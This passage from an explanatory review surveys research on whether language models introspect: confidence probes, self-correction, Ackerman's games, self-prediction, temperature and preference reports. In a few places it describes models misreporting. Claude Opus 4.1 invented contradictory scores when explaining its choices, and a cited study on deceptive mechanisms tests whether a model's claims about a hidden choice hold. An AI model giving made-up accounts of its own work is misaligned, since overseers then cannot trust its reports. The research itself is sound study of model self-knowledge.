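The newline state is therefore sufficient to restore most of the ability, but it isn't necessary. When the researchers replaced only that state with an average, sensitivity barely changed. Replacing the state at the last token of the answer reduced sensitivity much more, and replacing both states reduced it further at some middle layers. At layer 27, for example, sensitivity was 0.82 with only the last answer token's state replaced and 0.31 with both replaced. The two positions apparently carry overlapping information, so the model often needs only one of them.

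The outcome measured in these interventions was the model's Y or N verdict. The results are good evidence that a state formed before the request to verify can determine how the model responds to that request. No one has tested whether the same state causes the later change of answer, apart from the written verdict.

### Reasoning models that keep checking

Reasoning models have many chances to act on such a signal, because they often reach an answer and then keep checking it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six models into passages that each contained an answer, and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each passage. The probes predicted whether that answer was right with AUROCs mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one of the larger models on competition maths. They could also predict this, less accurately,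 well before the model had written the answer. Probes trained on maths did much worse on logic puzzles, so what they detected was not a general marker of correctness.

The researchers then used a probe to decide when one of the models, a small Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, should stop. When they ended the reasoning as soon as the probe's estimate that an answer was right reached 85 per cent, the model wrote about 24 per cent fewer tokens. Its accuracy was 88.2 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent when it reasoned to the end. Stopping after a fixed number of answers reduced accuracy considerably more for the same cut in tokens.

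Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information. The saving shows that the model often kept checking answers that its hidden states already indicated were right. But it may still have checked doubtful answers more often, which would be a partial use of the signal. Its training may also have done little to encourage stopping early, if it rewarded right answers and did not penalise length.

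The signal may also reflect information that a reader could get from the reasoning itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, when the model had not yet stated an answer, its hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier using the words of the prompt and the reasoning. The hidden states did not beat every reader of the text at predicting which questions the model would get right, but they still helped distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The same-question comparison is more useful here because the difficulty is the same for both answers.

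### Keep or switch

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the model inspects itself. Let $c$ be any internal quantity that tends to be higher for right answers, and $\tau$ a threshold. The model could follow the rule

$$\text{keep the answer if } c \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise change it}$$

without representing $c$ as its own confidence.

A program outside the model can choose which answers to revise simply by counting how often the model's repeated answers match. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 100 school maths questions repeatedly and counted it as confident where its answers agreed, which gave 87 confident questions and 13 unsure ones. Telling the model that its answer contained problems lowered its accuracy on the confident set from 82.75 to 77.35 per cent, but raised it on the unsure set from 27.69 to 39.23 per cent. Overall, accuracy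 fell from 75.6 to 72.4 per cent when the model revised every answer, and rose to 77.1 per cent when it revised only the unsure ones, a gain of one or two questions out of 100.

Training could teach a model the same rule of keeping an answer when confident and changing it when unsure. Kumaran and colleagues suggest this may explain earlier results in which further training improved self-correction. The model may have learned the rule without getting any better at finding mistakes. This could also explain some of the gain from SCoRe, since a reward for improving between attempts favours leaving right answers alone.

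Li and colleagues also prompted models to keep an answer if they were very confident in it and to update it otherwise. With this prompt, GPT-4's average accuracy over five tests rose from 85.1 to 86.6 per cent, whereas telling it to find problems lowered it to 82.5 per cent. The first prompt may have helped GPT-4 consult its confidence, but most of the difference between the two prompts could also have arisen because the first led to fewer changes.

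Kumaran and colleagues reply that the newline signal is second-order, but they use the term differently from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel. In their theory, taken from neuroscience, a first-order system uses one signal both to choose an answer and to set its confidence, while a second-order system evaluates the chosen answer by a partly separate process. They argue that only a second-order system can detect its own errors, because a first-order system always chooses the answer it rates most probable. That claim is too strong, because if the most probable of five answers has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a first-order system can still conclude that its answer is probably wrong, although it can't prefer another one. The better evidence for a separate evaluation is that token probabilities predict so poorly which errors Gemma catches.

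A separate evaluation of an answer can still be entirely about the world. The researchers showed Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o, labelled as a candidate's, and it seems to have judged them by the same process. It rejected 69 per cent of the plausible answers and 98 per cent of the unrelated ones, and probes on the newline state again predicted its verdicts almost perfectly. The signal seems to represent how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote it. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection, just as they would not count a judgement about a film review.

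### What would separate a signal from a representation of it

One test is whether a model can use its confidence in a new way when asked, which a fixed rule could not do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied. It declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence on an earlier run, without the option to decline, helped predict which questions it would decline. But it did not follow the instruction closely. When its earlier confidence was 80 per cent, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46 per cent. A higher threshold may just have made it more cautious overall, while the same first-order signal determined which questions it declined.

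In the same study, Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma more or less willing to answer by adding a vector to its hidden states. The share of questions it declined ranged from 7 to 66.5 per cent. They had built the vector by contrasting questions where Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining with questions where it only slightly preferred answering. Adding the vector could therefore directly change the model's tendency to answer, without acting through any representation of its confidence. The researchers say that their results are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish it.

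A more decisive test would separate "this answer is probably wrong" from "I nearly gave a different answer". For instance, a model can assign nearly equal probability to two names for the same city, either of which would be correct. A model that represented its own state could report the near tie and still keep its answer. A model that only had a signal of how well an answer fits could not distinguish this case from one where it strongly favored one name.

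### Whether the prompt alone explains revision

In the experiments on Gemma and Qwen, restoring one hidden state from before the models were asked to verify a trivia answer changed their verdict, although the request was the same. At least for these verdicts, this refutes the strongest form of the claim that the prompt drives revision, which is that a model reacts only to the critical wording and not to anything it computed beforehand.

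A weaker form of the claim still stands, which is that a model rereads the question and its answer and judges the answer as it would anyone else's. Such a rereading would produce the newline state. In the error-detection study, that state was not left over from writing the answer, because the researchers had pasted the answer into a new prompt with different wording.

Visible text also strongly affects how often a model changes its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave Gemma 3 12B questions with two options, then advice from a fictitious second model and a chance to answer again. Gemma changed its first answer 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced it with "xx". Its initial confidence was the same in both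 conditions because the researchers hid the answer only after Gemma had given it.

To refute the weaker claim, an experimenter would need high-confidence and low-confidence answers that look equally doubtful to other capable models. The answers would also have to stay in the conversation where the model wrote them, with no written verdict or confidence score. If swapping the stored states of the two kinds of answer then reversed which ones the model retracted, rereading the text could not explain the reversal.

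## Telling a model its unseen earlier answer was wrong

A model can judge its earlier answer by rereading it if the answer is still in the conversation. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) removed the answer from the conversation. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't describe their mental states but can act on them, for instance by skipping a test when they are unsure. Ackerman likewise ignored what models say about themselves and scored what they did in two games.

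### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, a model first answers a set of questions, such as in which of four years a designer took up a post at a printing museum in Wisconsin. In a new conversation, the model sees one of these questions with its earlier answer blanked out, followed by the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." and the question again. The model gets this message whether or not its earlier answer was correct.

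A person retaking an old test could do this without remembering any answers. They would see which answer came to mind and choose another if the question had been marked wrong. A model could do the same if it can anticipate its own answer and avoid giving it.

Models also change some answers just because the prompt looks different. To measure this, Ackerman ran a neutral version with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If $n$ is the share of answers that a model changes after the neutral message, and $c$ the share it changes after being told it was wrong, then

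$$\text{lift} = \frac{c - n}{1 - n}$$

Suppose a model changes 30 per cent of its answers after the neutral message and 51 per cent after the critical one. The criticism adds 21 percentage points out of a possible 70, so the lift is 0.30. A model that always changed its answer when told it was wrong would have a lift of 1, and one that changed its answer equally often after either message would have a lift of 0.

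The neutral message contains neither the criticism nor the request for a different answer, so the lift reflects both. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, also tested the milder message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose again." With the stronger message, the share of changed answers was only about 3 points higher on science questions and 4 points higher on factual ones.

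Many models had a positive lift, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But even the best made only about half the changes they should have. Picking one of the four options at random, without knowing the earlier answer, would have changed the answer 75 per cent of the time, and every model fell well short of that.

### Other ways to change an answer

A model told that its unseen earlier answer was wrong might change its answer more often without predicting what that earlier answer was. Ackerman considered three ways it could do this: picking at random, picking an option that looks implausible, or choosing with more randomness than usual. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models whose output probabilities were available.

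Every model with a positive lift did better on the questions it had originally got wrong than it would have by picking at random. A model that picked implausible options would not favour the one it had originally ranked second. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 moved to its original second choice in 57 per cent of its changes on science questions and 71 per cent on factual ones, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

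Noise would make the output distribution more spread out. Researchers measure this spread by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A 55 to 45 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and a 99 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits. For several models, entropy was higher after the criticism than on the original test, which would fit the noise strategy. The blank in the conversation could also have raised entropy, although most of these models had no such rise after the neutral message.

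The table lists the strategies that could still explain each model's lift after these tests.

| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | None of the three | None of the three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning off | None of the three | No lift |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off | Noise | Noise |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No lift | Noise |
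| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, reasoning on | Implausible options | Implausible options |
| DeepSeek Chat | No lift | Implausible options |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No lift | No lift |

Only the three OpenAI models had a lift on both sets that none of the strategies explained.

### Computing the answer again

A sceptic can reply that these models simply work out the answer again. The sceptic must be right that they don't remember the first run, because the second conversation is separate and its cache contains nothing from the run that produced the original answer.

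Even within one conversation, a later answer may not reveal an earlier choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game where a model has to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the temperature is zero up to that point, the model is in the same state in every run. When the experimenter then raises the temperature and asks for the number, different runs can produce different numbers, so the model can't have settled on those numbers when it wrote "DONE".

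But to succeed at the Second Chance Game, a model has to work out its answer again and then avoid it. If it only worked out the answer again, it would repeat it. The prompt asks for a different answer without identifying the earlier one, so the critical wording can explain why a model changes its answer more often, but not which option it moves away from. That has to come from the model's own processing of the question.

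This still doesn't show that the model represents the rejected option as its own earlier answer. Suppose the criticism makes whichever option currently leads less attractive by dividing its probability by three. With a split of 55% to 45%, the leading option drops to about 18% and the model switches to the other. With a split of 99% to 1%, it drops to 33% and the model keeps its answer. A model following this rule would usually move to its second choice, as GPT-4.1 did, but it would do the same if the message said that somebody else's answer was wrong. Comparing the two messages would therefore be a useful further test.

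The rule also fits the finding that models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain on the original test. If they were anticipating their answers, we would expect more changes when they had been confident, since a model can be surest of what it said when one option had 99 per cent probability. The interim report did find that pattern in a smaller group of models, but the later paper found more changes under uncertainty in every model it could check. The rule can't fully explain GPT-4.1's results, however, because it would tend to even out the probabilities on questions where the model started out confident, whereas GPT-4.1's entropy fell after the criticism.

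Grok 3's results suggest that a model can produce its earlier answer without being able to avoid it. In the other game, it sometimes gave, unprompted, the answer it would have given to a short-answer question, and this often matched its answer on the original test. But criticism did not make it change its answers more often on the same sets of questions.

Much smaller models seem not to make the inference. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) told eight models with at most 1.7 billion weights that a move in Sokoban, Connect Four or Othello had failed. When the message described the failure without naming the move, the models kept their preferences among moves. When the message named the move, a model became less likely to play it if it had already been inclined to. Otherwise the model became more likely to play it, apparently because it copied the move from the text. Gumaan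 chose most of the failed moves by altering a correct one, so a model had less reason than in the Second Chance Game to assume that its preferred move had failed.

A prompt can also make a model change many of its answers by naming the alternative. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma advice from a fictitious second model and sometimes hid Gemma's first answer. When the advice favoured the other option, Gemma switched 85 per cent of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39 per cent if it was visible. Gemma did not need to anticipate its own answer to switch, because the advice named the other option.

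Newer models can still fail to predict their own answers, even when they have all the information they need to do so. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to a school maths problem, which changed GPT-5.5's usual answer from 623 to 622. When they showed GPT-5.5 the edit and asked whether it would change its answer, the model said no. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake. Some smaller models did better on this kind of question than several of the strongest ones, when each was compared with a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome.

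### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's other game, which involves no criticism, tests whether a model can tell which questions it will get wrong. This is a separate ability from anticipating a particular answer. The model first sees 50 questions with its own answers, and learns which of them a fictitious teammate, whose score the experimenter sets, got right. For each new question, the model then either answers or passes the question to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. It therefore has to compare its own chances on each question with the teammate's general record.

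Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on 447 science questions and 500 factual ones. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

A model could do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. The analysis therefore controlled for topic, type of answer, question length and the question's share of non-alphabetic characters. For the science questions, it also used human difficulty ratings. Where a model's output probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

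The results are partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for the control variables. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The highest partial correlation between answering a question correctly on the original test and choosing to answer it in the game was 0.3. Many models had a statistically significant correlation on some question sets, but few had one on all four.

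A model can be confident and wrong, so correctness is a crude measure of any self-knowledge it has. Ackerman therefore also compared each model's decisions about whether to answer with the entropy of its original output distribution. Models were more likely to answer when that distribution had been concentrated on one option, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model can't look up those probabilities, but it could be using a related signal from its earlier layers, of the kind that probes can detect.

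The models often relied on how hard a question looked instead. Surface features, including a model's estimate of what educated people would know, often predicted the model's decisions at least as well as its own earlier uncertainty did. Some of these cues misled the models. Nearly 30 per cent of the features that significantly predicted passing were associated with better performance. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

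The game reduced this problem compared with simpler methods. When Ackerman just asked models how confident they were, their ratings depended more on surface features, and usually less on their original uncertainty, than their decisions in the game did. Models' decisions also depended more on apparent difficulty in a version without a teammate, where they could only answer or pass.

The models also changed some of their answers from the original test when they chose to answer in the game. This limited how high the correlations could go, since a model might correctly judge its chances in the game and still seem to have misjudged its earlier answer.

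Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough for the pair to beat the better of the two alone. The pair led by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

### Training and the willingness to pass

Some models were reluctant to pass questions even to a teammate that had answered every question correctly. Ackerman suggests that habits from later training cause this reluctance and may explain GPT-5's weak results. A model with such a habit could have a good signal of its own confidence but hardly use it.

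Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions when the prompt allowed it to, and the explanations contradicted one another. It wrote in one reply that it had answered 32 of the first 50 questions correctly, and in another that it had answered 32 of them incorrectly. The game had given it no feedback on its own answers, so it had invented both scores. This is a good reason to score decisions rather than explanations.

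OpenAI's models stood out in the Second Chance Game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out in the Delegate Game. Ackerman takes such differences between models of similar ability as a sign that training after pretraining matters. That is plausible, but the companies' models also differ in size, design and pretraining data, and the games can't show which of these factors caused the differences.

In a later test with a similar choice, Kumaran and colleagues found a clearer role for confidence. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, then saw them again and could decline to answer. It declined 57 per cent and got 69 per cent of the rest right, compared with 64 per cent of the full set. Its confidence on the first run predicted its decisions about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, the availability of relevant information or features of the wording did. The measure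 of difficulty was GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options reordered, so it reflected what this model found hard. But Kumaran and colleagues did not control for how hard GPT-4o would expect people to find each question, which was among the strongest influences in the Delegate Game.

Expressions of doubt can also change whether a model seeks help. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted words of confidence or doubt into models' reasoning before the models decided whether to answer or to use a tool. Across 18 combinations of model and task, models chose the tool more often after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But these changes had little connection with whether the models needed help. Typically, only 42 per cent of the changed decisions suited the model's ability on the problem, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on problems at random.

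## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

If a model inspects itself, it should have information about itself that another observer with the same evidence lacks. The Delegate Game could not show this because it had no other observer. A model that delegated the right questions may have used information that a second model could have learned from the first model's record.

Researchers can test whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can by giving both the same facts about the model and comparing their predictions. If the model predicts itself better, it probably draws on something besides those facts. The result is weaker evidence of introspection when the outsider is very different from the model, because almost any model will look introspective in that comparison.

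### Training models to predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether several OpenAI models and Llama 3.1 70B could predict their own answers better than an outsider could. They gave a model a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt and asked the model about a property of the answer it would give. For example, if a model continues "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", it should predict that the second letter of its answer would be "o". They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

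At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a program that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task not in the training set. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and Llama's from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

They created the outsiders by training GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and Llama on examples of GPT-4o's. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

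| Model being predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2 per cent. However, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

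The trained models also reproduced some of their own uncertainty. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. When asked for the second letter of the animal it would name, it should say "a" 70 per cent of the time. On such a task, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its behaviour fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, had a gap of 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so Llama could not have learned the alternatives' probabilities from them. But Llama gave the letter about as often as it would have named a matching animal, without stating a probability, and this doesn't require it to represent one.

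In a further test, after GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers.

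### Answering the question inside the question

Critics objected that a model can do all this by ignoring the hypothetical. If it is asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to name the next country, it may treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next country?" and simply work out the country and take the letter. A model beats an outsider at this because it tends to answer the same question the same way, whereas the outsider has to learn another model's habits. The objection also fits the changed behaviour, because a model whose answers have changed will also give a different letter.

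Binder and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that the model simulates itself. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", the middle layers might arrive at "Fuji" and later layers extract its second letter, "u". The researchers point out that models not trained for the task did badly, so models don't automatically treat the hypothetical as a rephrased question, but a critic can answer that training taught them to.

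The two accounts describe nearly the same computation, but differ on whether the model represents "Fuji" as what it would say or only as the answer. In both, the prediction depends on the model's internal processing, and another model without that processing predicts less accurately. This may not count as privileged access under the definition that limits an outsider's computation, because anyone who can ask Llama the original question can read off the second letter, using about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it. Song and colleagues, who proposed that definition, nevertheless cite the result as evidence of privileged access.

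The accounts imply different results when a model's eventual behaviour differs from its immediate answer to the embedded question, and here the evidence mostly favours the critics. The trained models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-simulation can explain that failure, since a model can't work through a whole story before producing its next token. But an earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), also tested whether models could predict when hints or follow-up questions would influence their answers, and they predicted this no better for themselves than for other models. If a model can predict its own answers but not whether "are you sure?" would change them, it lacks the self-knowledge most relevant to correction. The training also did not clearly improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

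Some newer evidence points the other way. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models without training them to predict themselves. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and identifying which of several similar questions had led to it. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021).

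Their test with ethical dilemmas bears more directly on the critics' objection. The researchers recorded which of two actions GPT 5.2 chose after written reasoning. They then asked it to answer without reasoning, either by choosing immediately or by predicting what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. If GPT 5.2 had ignored the hypothetical, the predictions and the immediate choices should have been about the same.

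This doesn't show that GPT 5.2 had access to a decision it hadn't yet made. Asking a model to predict its considered choice may just make it consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues found something like this in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, where the request made attention at one late layer spread more evenly over the text. Imposing that pattern on a run where the model chose immediately reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift in its preference.

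They also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then became more likely to give the learned word when asked what its first word would be, although its training had never included questions about its first word. A learned connection between a question and a word can therefore affect what the model says about its own behaviour without the model inspecting how it would respond.

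### Comparing a model with its near twin

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different data, so Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o can merely because GPT-4o isn't similar enough to it. A fairer test would use an outsider almost identical to Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this resemblance in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

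The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured a model's preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ directly from the probabilities it assigned to them:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly its reply favoured $S_1$, which they called $\Delta\text{Meta}$. If model A draws on its own probabilities when it replies, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should match its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ better than that of a very similar model B.

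The models' replies and their probabilities both usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the two measures agreed only weakly about how strong the preference was. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between the measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. One model's replies matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. Once the researchers controlled for that similarity, a model's replies had no extra connection with its own probabilities.

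Judging grammar might be an unusually hard form of self-report, so in a second experiment the models only had to say which of two words better continued a text. This is the kind of choice they make at every token. The texts came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Again, no model showed special knowledge of its own probabilities.

The comparisons between near twins could have missed a small effect, because the twins' probabilities were so alike that even a model with perfect access to its own would barely have outperformed its twin. Requiring a model to outperform its twin may also be too strict in principle, since the twin can predict the model by working out what it would do itself. An identical twin can often guess a sibling's taste in food, but this doesn't show that the sibling lacks access to their own taste. However, models showed no advantage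 in the less similar pairs either, where there was more room for one.

Another difference is that Binder and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about themselves, while Song and colleagues tested for the ability without such training. The negative result therefore doesn't refute the positive one, but it does weaken the inference that a model inspects itself if it predicts itself better than GPT-4o does. A useful next step would be to train a model very similar to Llama on Llama's behaviour and measure how much of the 17-point gap remained.

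### Guessing the temperature

A model's answers depend on its internal states, so it can always respond to a question about an answer by answering the original question again. Temperature seems better to ask about, because the user or developer sets it and the conversation doesn't mention it.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and use that sentence to judge its temperature. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". Comşa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because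 the setting affected the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They present these as examples and don't claim that the model was usually right.

Song and colleagues tested how reliable such reports are, using two GPT-4 models and two newer Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked the models for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), sometimes specifying that it be "factual" or "crazy". Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. The models evidently based their reports on how strange the sentence was.

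In a second experiment, each model judged sentences written by itself and by the other three. A model that had just written a sentence was no more accurate about its own temperature than another model reading the same sentence. None of these judgements were better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show that outsiders are good at the task.

The models' failure is easy to understand from how software applies temperature. The network finishes its run with a score $z_i$ for each possible token, and the software then divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

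$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the same text, the network computes the same hidden states and scores at any temperature. Temperature can affect them only after the software has picked a token and added it to the text. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, A has a 99 per cent chance of being picked and B has a 1 per cent chance. B's chance rises to about 9 per cent at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 0.01 per cent at 0.5.

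*Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection* (Kind, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case in which someone sets a high temperature but places the dull sentence about elephants in the model's reply, followed by reasoning that the temperature must be low. The model then completes the reply with "LOW". Kind proposes a stricter test, in which the model's report must change with its internal state while the prompt stays the same. Reports of temperature can't pass this test, because temperature doesn't affect the network's computation on a fixed prompt.

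A model could still have an advantage over an outsider when the text is several sentences long. At a high temperature, the software often picks tokens to which the network gave a low probability. If the model could compare its text with traces of its earlier predictions, it could tell how often this had happened, while an outsider would have to guess those predictions. This would be a use of privileged information, but the results of Song and colleagues show no sign of it.

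### Reporting preferences learned in training

Kind suggested using fine-tuning to vary a model's internal state. For example, one could train a model to end its sentences with an ellipsis and then ask it how it had been trained. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did something similar with much more detailed preferences.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly made one kind of choice. One character, Macbeth, chose between condos that differed in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose whichever option $o$ had the higher total:

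$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. The models then made new choices on the characters' behalf, and the researchers used these to work out the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, so the model couldn't infer the weights by looking back at its choices.

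The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used. Before the models were fine-tuned on the choices, their reports were nearly unrelated to the new weights, so general knowledge of what people like in a condo can't explain the results.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
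| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The same kind of training also helped with 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to make up themselves. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Plunkett and colleagues cite a best result of about 0.80 for people describing their own choices.

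These are impressively accurate reports of something the training examples never stated. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The same fine-tuning that taught a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's taste. Similarly, a reader who has seen a character turn down several apartments with low ceilings can describe the character's taste without examining their own choices. Singh and colleagues also note that such reports may come from stored self-knowledge, without the model monitoring a decision as it makes it.

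To help separate these explanations, researchers could train an outsider on the same choices and see whether it reports the weights just as well. The study had no such outsider, and its untrained models had none of the evidence. Researchers could also alter the part of the model that produces the choices and see whether the reports change with it. If the reports still described the old weights, the information behind them would have to be stored separately.

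The results for the new characters are harder to attribute to stored facts, since no training examples described them. But the weights a model invents for these characters probably reflect common opinion, which the model can also use in its reports. Some of the improvement may come from learning to express preferences as numbers.

### Labels taken from hidden states

Researchers can ask a model about its hidden states instead of its behaviour. People have no words for most directions in a network's activity, so the model has to learn what the question means from examples. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method for this from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity and try to change it.

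Ji-An and colleagues ran Llama and Qwen models on short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens to get a vector $\bar{h}$, and chose a direction $w$ in the space of hidden states. The sentence received a label according to where it fell along that direction:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar{h} > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

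Here $c$ is a cutoff. The researchers put many labeled sentences in a prompt, then asked the model to label a new one.

Llama 3.1 8B got better as the number of examples increased. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. It did fairly well on directions along which the hidden states varied a lot, and worse where they varied little. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and called this part a "metacognitive space". They describe their method as a form of ordinary learning from examples in a prompt, and don't claim that it reveals abilities beyond those already seen in such learning.

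The labels came from hidden states, but the sentences determine the hidden states. If label 1 mostly goes to sentences about kind acts, a model can learn to predict the label by recognising kind acts, without inspecting its own activity. In one of two tests of this possibility, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before calculating the moral direction $w$. The resulting direction was still a property of the hidden states, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

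For the directions of greatest variation, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each token before the network's first layer. These numbers are the same wherever a token appears, so they contain nothing the model has computed from the sentence. Given the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as Llama did.

Llama could still have access to such directions despite failing with shuffled labels. A direction that matches nothing in the text may be very hard to learn from a few hundred examples, even for a model that could read it. But the original study's successes no longer count as evidence of access, since a classifier that only counted words could achieve them.

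### Reporting which answer is winning

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured an internal quantity with a clearer role in the model's answers, namely how strongly its hidden states represented each answer as it reasoned. They gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital.

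To do this, they copied a hidden state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, the hidden state scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The belief dominance of answer $b$ is the average score over all the positions in the reasoning $g$ and all $L$ layers:

$$\text{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L} \sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

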